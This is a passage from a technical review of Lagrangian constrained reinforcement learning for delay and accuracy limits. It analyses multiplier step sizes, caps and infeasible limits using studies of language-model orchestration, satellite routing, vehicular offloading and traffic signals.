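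$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,Y-\alpha\}\big]\le\delta\quad\text{implies}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Y)\le\alpha+\frac{\delta}{1-\beta}.$$

An operator could hold the slowest 10% of tasks to a mean of 60 milliseconds by setting $\alpha=40$ and limiting the average charge to 2 milliseconds, since $40+2/0.1=60$. A virtual queue can enforce this limit too. In every slot, the queue adds the time that tasks already past the threshold spend waiting and subtracts $\delta$ for each accepted task, so abandoning a late task doesn't avoid the charge.

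A poorly chosen threshold makes the bound too loose. In the first section's ten-task run, seven tasks took 8 milliseconds and three took 48, so the slowest 10% average 48. With a threshold of 40, the average charge is 2.4 and the bound is 64, which exceeds a 60-millisecond limit even though the run meets it. With a threshold of 48, the charge is zero and the bound is exact. The best threshold is the delay that separates the slowest group from the rest, which is unknown before training. Tabas and colleagues estimated it by training once with a threshold of zero and measuring the result.

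The test had two simulated agents moving towards targets that they couldn't both reach without breaking a joint limit on their positions. The modified penalties enforced the chance and CVaR constraints better than the original penalty, which made the agents too cautious in the CVaR test and reduced their reward. The agents also found safer policies during training when the critic estimated reward and constraint cost separately and combined them using the current multiplier, because its estimates then didn't go out of date when the multiplier changed.

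He, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Risk-Aware Multi-Agent Packet Routing for Ultra-Dense LEO Satellite Networks*, tested a CVaR limit on delay itself. They simulated 1,584 satellites, each of which chose where to send packets next using only local information. One version of the method set a 10-millisecond limit on the mean time packets spent in queues over their whole journey, and the other applied that limit to the mean for the slowest quarter of packets.

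| Limit of 10 ms on | Mean queueing delay | Mean of slowest quarter | Packets over 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | 8.9 ms | 16.0 ms | 38.6% |
| The slowest quarter | 4.8 ms | 8.9 ms | 5.8% |

The first version met its limit although more than a third of packets took longer than 10 milliseconds. The second also reduced total delivery time, from 64.6 to 61.5 milliseconds. A stricter limit can't improve the best achievable reward, so either the first version hadn't found its best policy, or the reward, which had several other terms, didn't track delivery time closely. He and colleagues acknowledge that no theory guarantees a zero duality gap for several agents with partial information, so these results are supported only by simulation.

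Tail limits also need more data. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that an estimate of CVaR for the worst 5% of outcomes effectively uses only about 5% of the samples, or 50 out of 1,000 tasks. The problem is worse in a queue because slow tasks tend to come from the same few bursts, so they carry less independent information.

A strict limit on the overall share of late tasks doesn't control how often a run goes wrong, because the late tasks could all fall in the same few runs. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) instead limits the probability that a run overspends its budget within a fixed number of steps. After training, the method tests the policy on new runs and calculates an upper confidence bound on that probability. It accepts the policy if the bound is within the allowed level and otherwise reports the result as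 unresolved. With a standard binomial test at 95% confidence, certifying that at most 5% of runs break a limit requires at least 59 test runs, even if none of them breaks it.

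## How well do these methods work in systems where delay matters?

Fox and colleagues tested their offloading method on simulated devices with a few hundred states each. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use Lagrange multipliers in larger systems, some of which run real language models under live traffic. Of the five systems below, only one sets a limit on mean delay, and it exceeds that limit in some of its tests.

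### A latency budget for teams of language models

*INFRAMIND* (Kabir, Zheng and Lou, 2026) studies programs in which several language-model agents work together to answer a question, for example by checking one another's answers. Many questions are in progress at once, and they all share five models running on two graphics processors. When a question arrives, a planner chooses how many agents will work on it, what role each has and who passes results to whom. Before each agent's turn, an executor picks one of the five models and one of three prompts, which ask for a direct answer, a brief outline or thorough reasoning. Both the planner and the executor can see the queue at every model.

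Each question has a budget of $\beta$ seconds. Let $Y$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $L$ be the latency, the time from question to answer. The problem is

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[Y]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[L/\beta]\le 1 .$$

The planner and the executor use the same multiplier $\lambda$ to penalize latency. The planner's reward is $Y-\lambda L/\beta$, and the executor's reward for a call that takes $\ell$ seconds is $Y-\lambda\ell/\beta$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and a budget of $\beta=300$ seconds, a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of a correct answer justifies at most 30 extra seconds. If a long queue makes the stronger model 40 seconds slower, the executor should use the weaker one.

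A policy that can't see the queues must make the same choice whether they are short or long. Suppose the queue is short with probability $p$ and long otherwise, and the wrong choice incurs a loss of $\delta_0$ in the first case and $\delta_1$ in the second. Kabir and colleagues prove that the best such policy loses exactly $\min\{p\,\delta_0,(1-p)\,\delta_1\}$ compared with one that sees the queue. However, even an agent that sees the queue isn't penalized for lengthening it, because both rewards count only the question's own latency, not the time other questions spend waiting behind it.

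The researchers tested the system with questions arriving at random, at rates of 10, 50 and 100 a minute. They scored every answer against a 300-second deadline, although the policy had a 100-second budget on two of the five question sets.

| Question set | Policy's budget | Mean latency at 50 a minute | Mean latency at 100 a minute | Correct at 100 a minute | Correct within 300 s at 100 a minute |
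|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 300 s | 255 s | 290 s | 75.2% | 45.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 300 s | 319 s | 372 s | 59.8% | 30.8% |
| GSM-Hard | 300 s | 76 s | 80 s | 57.2% | 56.4% |
| MBPP | 100 s | 101 s | 167 s | 80.4% | 76.0% |
| HumanEval | 100 s | 8 s | 33 s | 100% | 100% |

Mean latency exceeded the policy's budget on MMLU-Pro and MBPP at both loads. On MATH it stayed within the budget, but the per-question scores show that many answers were late. At 50 questions a minute, 75.6% of answers were correct but only 42.6% were both correct and on time, so at least 33% of questions missed the deadline even though mean latency was 45 seconds below it. The low latencies on GSM-Hard are not evidence that a learned multiplier works, because the researchers fixed the multiplier at 0.02 and 0.04 for these two loads.

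INFRAMIND still did better than its competitors. At the highest load, it answered 45.0% of MATH questions correctly and on time, compared with 33.4% for MasRouter, which chooses models and roles from the question alone. Scheduling could explain part of that gap, since INFRAMIND served the most urgent calls first and MasRouter served them in order of arrival. In a separate test at 50 questions a minute, where both systems used the same scheduler and the same deadlines of 10 to 300 seconds, INFRAMIND answered 33.8% correctly and on time, and MasRouter answered 20.4%.

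The multiplier's contribution is harder to determine, because none of the competitors had a latency constraint and Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the shared penalty separately. Information about queues clearly helped. When they removed it and retrained the executor, mean latency on MMLU-Pro at the highest load rose from 373 to 739 seconds, and the share of answers on time fell from 55.0% to 37.4%. The learned choice of model and prompt helped less. Choosing both at random lowered the share of correct, on-time MATH answers only from 33.8% to 30.0%, and it cut mean latency from 160 to 102 seconds.

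### A fixed price for latency

Shi and colleagues reverse the roles in LAMaS, their system for speeding up the slowest chain of calls. They fix the weight on latency and use the multiplier for accuracy. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) is another version of the same work, with the same method and main results. The later version adds comparisons with single agents that use tools or correct their own answers. It also reports a correlation of 0.995 between latency and the amount of text generated along the slowest chain. The earlier version reports 0.90, which doesn't match the results table that both versions share.

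If $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $S_0$ is the accuracy floor, $T$ is latency in seconds and $C$ is the money spent, the reward is

$$\lambda_S\frac{S}{S_0}-0.005\,T-\lambda_c C .$$

The multiplier $\lambda_S$ starts at 1, so with a floor of 95% a correct answer is initially worth about 210 seconds.

LAMaS sets no latency limit, so its results are mean latencies over three runs rather than counts of violations. Those means depend heavily on the latency weight, the benchmark and the language model. The standard weight of 0.005 gave 21.0 seconds on HumanEval and 14.8 seconds on MMLU-Pro, while a weight of 0.05 gave 11.3 and 11.4 seconds. With two other language models, LAMaS took about 40 seconds on HumanEval and about 100 seconds on MMLU-Pro. An operator who had promised a mean of 25 seconds would have to search for a new weight after every change of benchmark or model.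 A Lagrange multiplier on latency would automate that search.

The accuracy floor is the accuracy the same system reaches on validation data when it trains without a latency penalty. On the test questions, LAMaS was within 0.25 percentage points of that unpenalised system on all four benchmarks, and slightly below it on two. A simpler version with a uniform latency penalty and no floor was 1.3 to 5.3 points less accurate than LAMaS. That version also lacked LAMaS's weighting by slowest chain and its early stopping, so the floor may explain only part of the difference.

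### How fast should the price move?

*PROTEUS* (Bhatti, Vaddina and Birru, 2026) gives rare direct evidence on the multiplier's step size, though in a system that involves neither delay nor several agents. A single router sends each query to one of several language models, minimising cost while keeping mean accuracy above a target that the operator can change at any time. With a step size above 1.0, the multiplier spiked erratically, for example from 0 to 1.8 within a few hundred training steps. Below 0.1, the router was slow to reach its targets. The researchers settled on 0.4.

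The price's step size of 0.4 is about a thousand times the policy's learning rate of 0.0003. This doesn't necessarily break the rule that the price must move more slowly than the policy, because the two numbers have different units. The learning rate applies to the weights of a neural network, and small changes to many weights can alter the network's behaviour considerably. The step size multiplies the gap between accuracy and its target. If accuracy is 5 points below target, a step size of 0.4 raises the price by 0.02. The price changes only once every five batches of training data, so at that rate it takes 250 batches to rise by 1.

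Random noise probably explains the spikes. If a batch contains 32 answers and 90% are correct on average, its measured accuracy typically differs from 90% by about 5 percentage points. With a step size of 1.0, this error moves the Lagrange multiplier by about 0.05 per update. Over 100 updates, the errors typically add up to about 0.5, even if the policy is exactly on target. Delay measurements in a queue are noisier because slow tasks come in bursts.

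The step-size range from 0.1 to 1.0 doesn't apply to other systems. A delay violation of 5 milliseconds is 0.005 in seconds and 5 in milliseconds, so the same step size can be too small or too large depending on the unit. Dividing delay by its limit, as Kabir and colleagues do, removes the units, but the right step size still depends on the noise and on how fast the policy learns. With their step size of 0.001, the multiplier needs more than 400 updates to rise by 0.1 when mean latency is 24% over its limit, as it was on MMLU-Pro at the highest load.

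LAMaS may have updated its multiplier too slowly for it to matter. With a step size of 0.01, the multiplier could rise by at most 0.01 per update, and the training settings imply only about 33 updates on HumanEval. When Shi and colleagues raised the floor there from 95% to 105% of the reference accuracy, measured accuracy rose from 94.7% to 96.2%, or two problems out of 131. The multiplier is unlikely to have caused this gain. The reward divides by $S_0$, so the higher floor cut the weight on a correct answer by almost 10%, and in 33 updates the multiplier could have offset less than half of that cut.

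PROTEUS met every accuracy target on held-out queries, while a competitor with its own Lagrangian constraint met 22% of them on one dataset and none on the other. Here too the multiplier contributed little, because the reward already puts more weight on quality when the target is higher. Removing the multiplier lowered accuracy by 0.27 and 0.53 percentage points on the two datasets.

### Cars and traffic lights

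The study of vehicular offloading by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a percentile limit on delay. A car's task succeeds if it finishes by its deadline and the car stays within range of any server it uses, and at least 95% of all tasks must succeed. In the main test, 30 cars drove simulated routes through central Melbourne and shared five roadside servers. Averaged over ten repetitions, the measured success rate was about 96%, which meets the requirement. Removing the multiplier lowered it to 91%, and this comparison isolates the multiplier's effect.

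However, this evidence is for the system as a whole. If all cars generate equally many tasks, one of the 30 could fail every task while the overall success rate stayed at 96.7%. The researchers also varied the number of cars from 10 to 50, but they reported only the weighted cost of delay and energy, so those tests don't show whether larger fleets met the limit.

Removing the multiplier also raised the weighted cost, from 0.37 to 0.39. Dropping a constraint can't raise the lowest achievable cost, so unless the difference is noise, the unconstrained training didn't find its best policy. Most proofs in this field assume that the learner finds an optimal or near-optimal policy for each value of the multiplier. In a system of this size, the learner may fall far enough short of that to reverse a comparison.

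The cars also learn from discounted rewards, although the limit applies to an undiscounted average. This does little harm here because the Lagrange multiplier responds to the measured, undiscounted success rate, and every task succeeds or fails within the one-second slot in which it starts, so no backlog carries over. In a real queue, a car with a discount factor of 0.95 would give a delay it causes 100 steps later only 0.6% of its proper weight. The multiplier would have to rise above its correct value to compensate.

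Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, treat each intersection as an agent that chooses which lights turn green. All agents share one reward based on the numbers of moving and waiting vehicles, so waiting is part of the objective but has no explicit limit. The constraints limit how long a light may stay green and how many turns in a row a light or signal phase may miss. If every light obeyed these rules, they would also bound the wait. For example, with at most 7 missed turns and 40 seconds per phase, no light could stay red for more than $8\times40=320$ seconds, apart from brief changeovers. However, the method only limits an average over all lights and intersections, so a single intersection can keep breaking the rules.

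Satheesh and Powell mainly change the signal used to adjust the price. By their account, an earlier method used the average "cost advantage", meaning how much more an action costs than the policy's usual behaviour. Under the current policy that average is zero whether or not the limit holds, so it is a poor guide. They instead train a network to predict the cost of each step, and compare its prediction with the limit. But their formula places the limit on a discounted sum of costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, that sum can be 100 times the cost per step, so the update enforces a far looser limit than the formula states. Their abstract reports improvements of 10% to 13% over three other algorithms and gives no violation rates.

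| Study | What the multiplier limits | Level of the evidence | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | Mean latency relative to a budget | Per query | Mean latency and the share of answers on time |
| Shi and colleagues | Mean accuracy | Average over queries | Mean accuracy and mean latency, with no latency limit |
| Bhatti and colleagues | Mean accuracy of a single router | Average over queries for each target | Share of accuracy targets met |
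| Wang and colleagues | Share of tasks that succeed | System-wide | Success rate in the main test, only cost for other fleet sizes |
| Satheesh and Powell | Breaches of signal-timing rules | Average over intersections | Headline improvements without violation rates |

### When traffic changes after training

Kabir and colleagues trained INFRAMIND on a mixture of loads, from 10 to 200 questions a minute, with one multiplier for all of them. The constraint therefore applies to the mixture, and low latency in quiet periods can offset high latency in busy ones. On MMLU-Pro, mean latency was 44, 319 and 372 seconds at the three test loads. With equally many questions at each load, the overall mean is 245 seconds, which meets the 300-second budget even though the system exceeds it at two of the three loads. An operator whose traffic stays at 100 questions a minute has no quiet periods to lower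 the mean. The multiplier does not correct this in operation, because INFRAMIND's policies stay fixed after training.

Changing only the timing of arrivals also made more answers late. With a 60-second budget and arrival times from a public record of steady traffic, INFRAMIND answered 44.8% of MATH questions on time. The share fell to 34.6% with a much burstier record, and mean latency was 132 seconds, more than twice the budget. MasRouter dropped further, from 39.6% to 18.6%, so INFRAMIND's ability to see the queues apparently reduced the effect of the bursts. In another test, delaying the queue readings by up to 10 seconds did no measurable harm in a system where answers took about six minutes on average.

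### When the price has a cap

Many implementations cap the multiplier at some maximum $\lambda^{\max}$. INFRAMIND's maximum is 1.0, and at that value using up the whole budget counts as heavily as a wrong answer. A cap keeps the penalty from overwhelming the reward, but the earlier proof that the average over training meets the limit no longer holds.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound that allows for the cap. Let $g_j$ be the shortfall in the success rate at update $j$, which is negative when there is slack, and let $C$ be its largest possible size. With step size $\eta$, the average shortfall over $J$ updates is at most

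$$\frac{\bar\rho}{\lambda^{\max}}+\frac{\lambda^{\max}}{2\eta J}+\frac{\eta C^2}{2\lambda^{\max}},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average of $\lambda_j g_j$, or zero if that average is negative. The last two terms shrink with longer training and a suitably small step size. With a cap of 1, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 updates, they add up to about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues attribute what remains of the first term to imperfect learning of the policy.

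The first term can also be large when learning is perfect. The earlier device switches from slow service (5 slots) to fast service (1 slot) when the multiplier reaches 0.5. If its limit is 2 slots and the multiplier is capped at 0.4, it always chooses slow service and stays 3 slots over the limit. Then $\bar\rho$ approaches $0.4\times3=1.2$, and dividing by the cap gives a bound of 3, which equals the violation. The cap has to exceed the multiplier needed to meet the limit, and the earlier bound from Slater's condition gives a safe value.

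### Limits that no policy can meet

If no policy can meet the delay limit, no cap on the Lagrange multiplier is high enough. Suppose the operator of the same device sets $D=0.5$. Even fast service takes 1 slot, so every policy exceeds the limit by at least half a slot. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.45 and then to 0.9, and the device switches to fast service. The delay can't fall any further, but each update still adds $0.1\times(1-0.5)=0.05$ to the multiplier. After another 1,000 updates the multiplier is 50.9, and the device behaves as it did at 0.9.

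The price's steady growth is a warning that the limit is out of reach, and dividing the growth per update by the step size gives the shortfall, $0.05/0.1=0.5$ slots. If the operator then corrects the limit to 2 slots, the inflated price falls by only 0.1 per update and takes 504 updates to return to 0.5. Until then the device serves every task fast and wastes half a unit of energy on each. Capping the price at 1.0 shortens the recovery to 5 updates but weakens the warning, because a price held at its cap can look like one that has converged.

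A feasible delay limit can become impossible to meet when traffic grows. The shared queue from earlier can meet its 0.25-second limit only if at most 6 tasks arrive each second. If users start sending 7, and the agents can neither refuse tasks nor send them elsewhere, every agent's Lagrange multiplier will rise without bound.

In published tests, researchers sometimes set impossible limits without disclosing that they are impossible. Bhatti and colleagues changed their router's accuracy target during operation, and the router met the target 77% of the time on one dataset. Even choosing the best model for every query would reach only 91.4% accuracy on that dataset, but some tests raised the target to 92% or 95%. In a test where the target rose steadily from 80% to 95%, about a quarter of the targets were impossible to meet. On the other dataset, where the highest achievable accuracy is 98.6%,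 the router met its targets 82% to 86% of the time, and impossible targets can't explain those failures.

The highest accuracy floor for LAMaS was probably impossible to meet too. It was 5% above the reference accuracy. Without a latency penalty, the system scored 95.7% on HumanEval's test problems, so if the reference accuracy was similar, the floor was just over 100%. The multiplier in LAMaS has no cap, so it would have grown without bound with enough training. But with a shortfall of about 4%, each update adds only about 0.0004, so the multiplier would have risen by little more than 0.01 after 33 updates.
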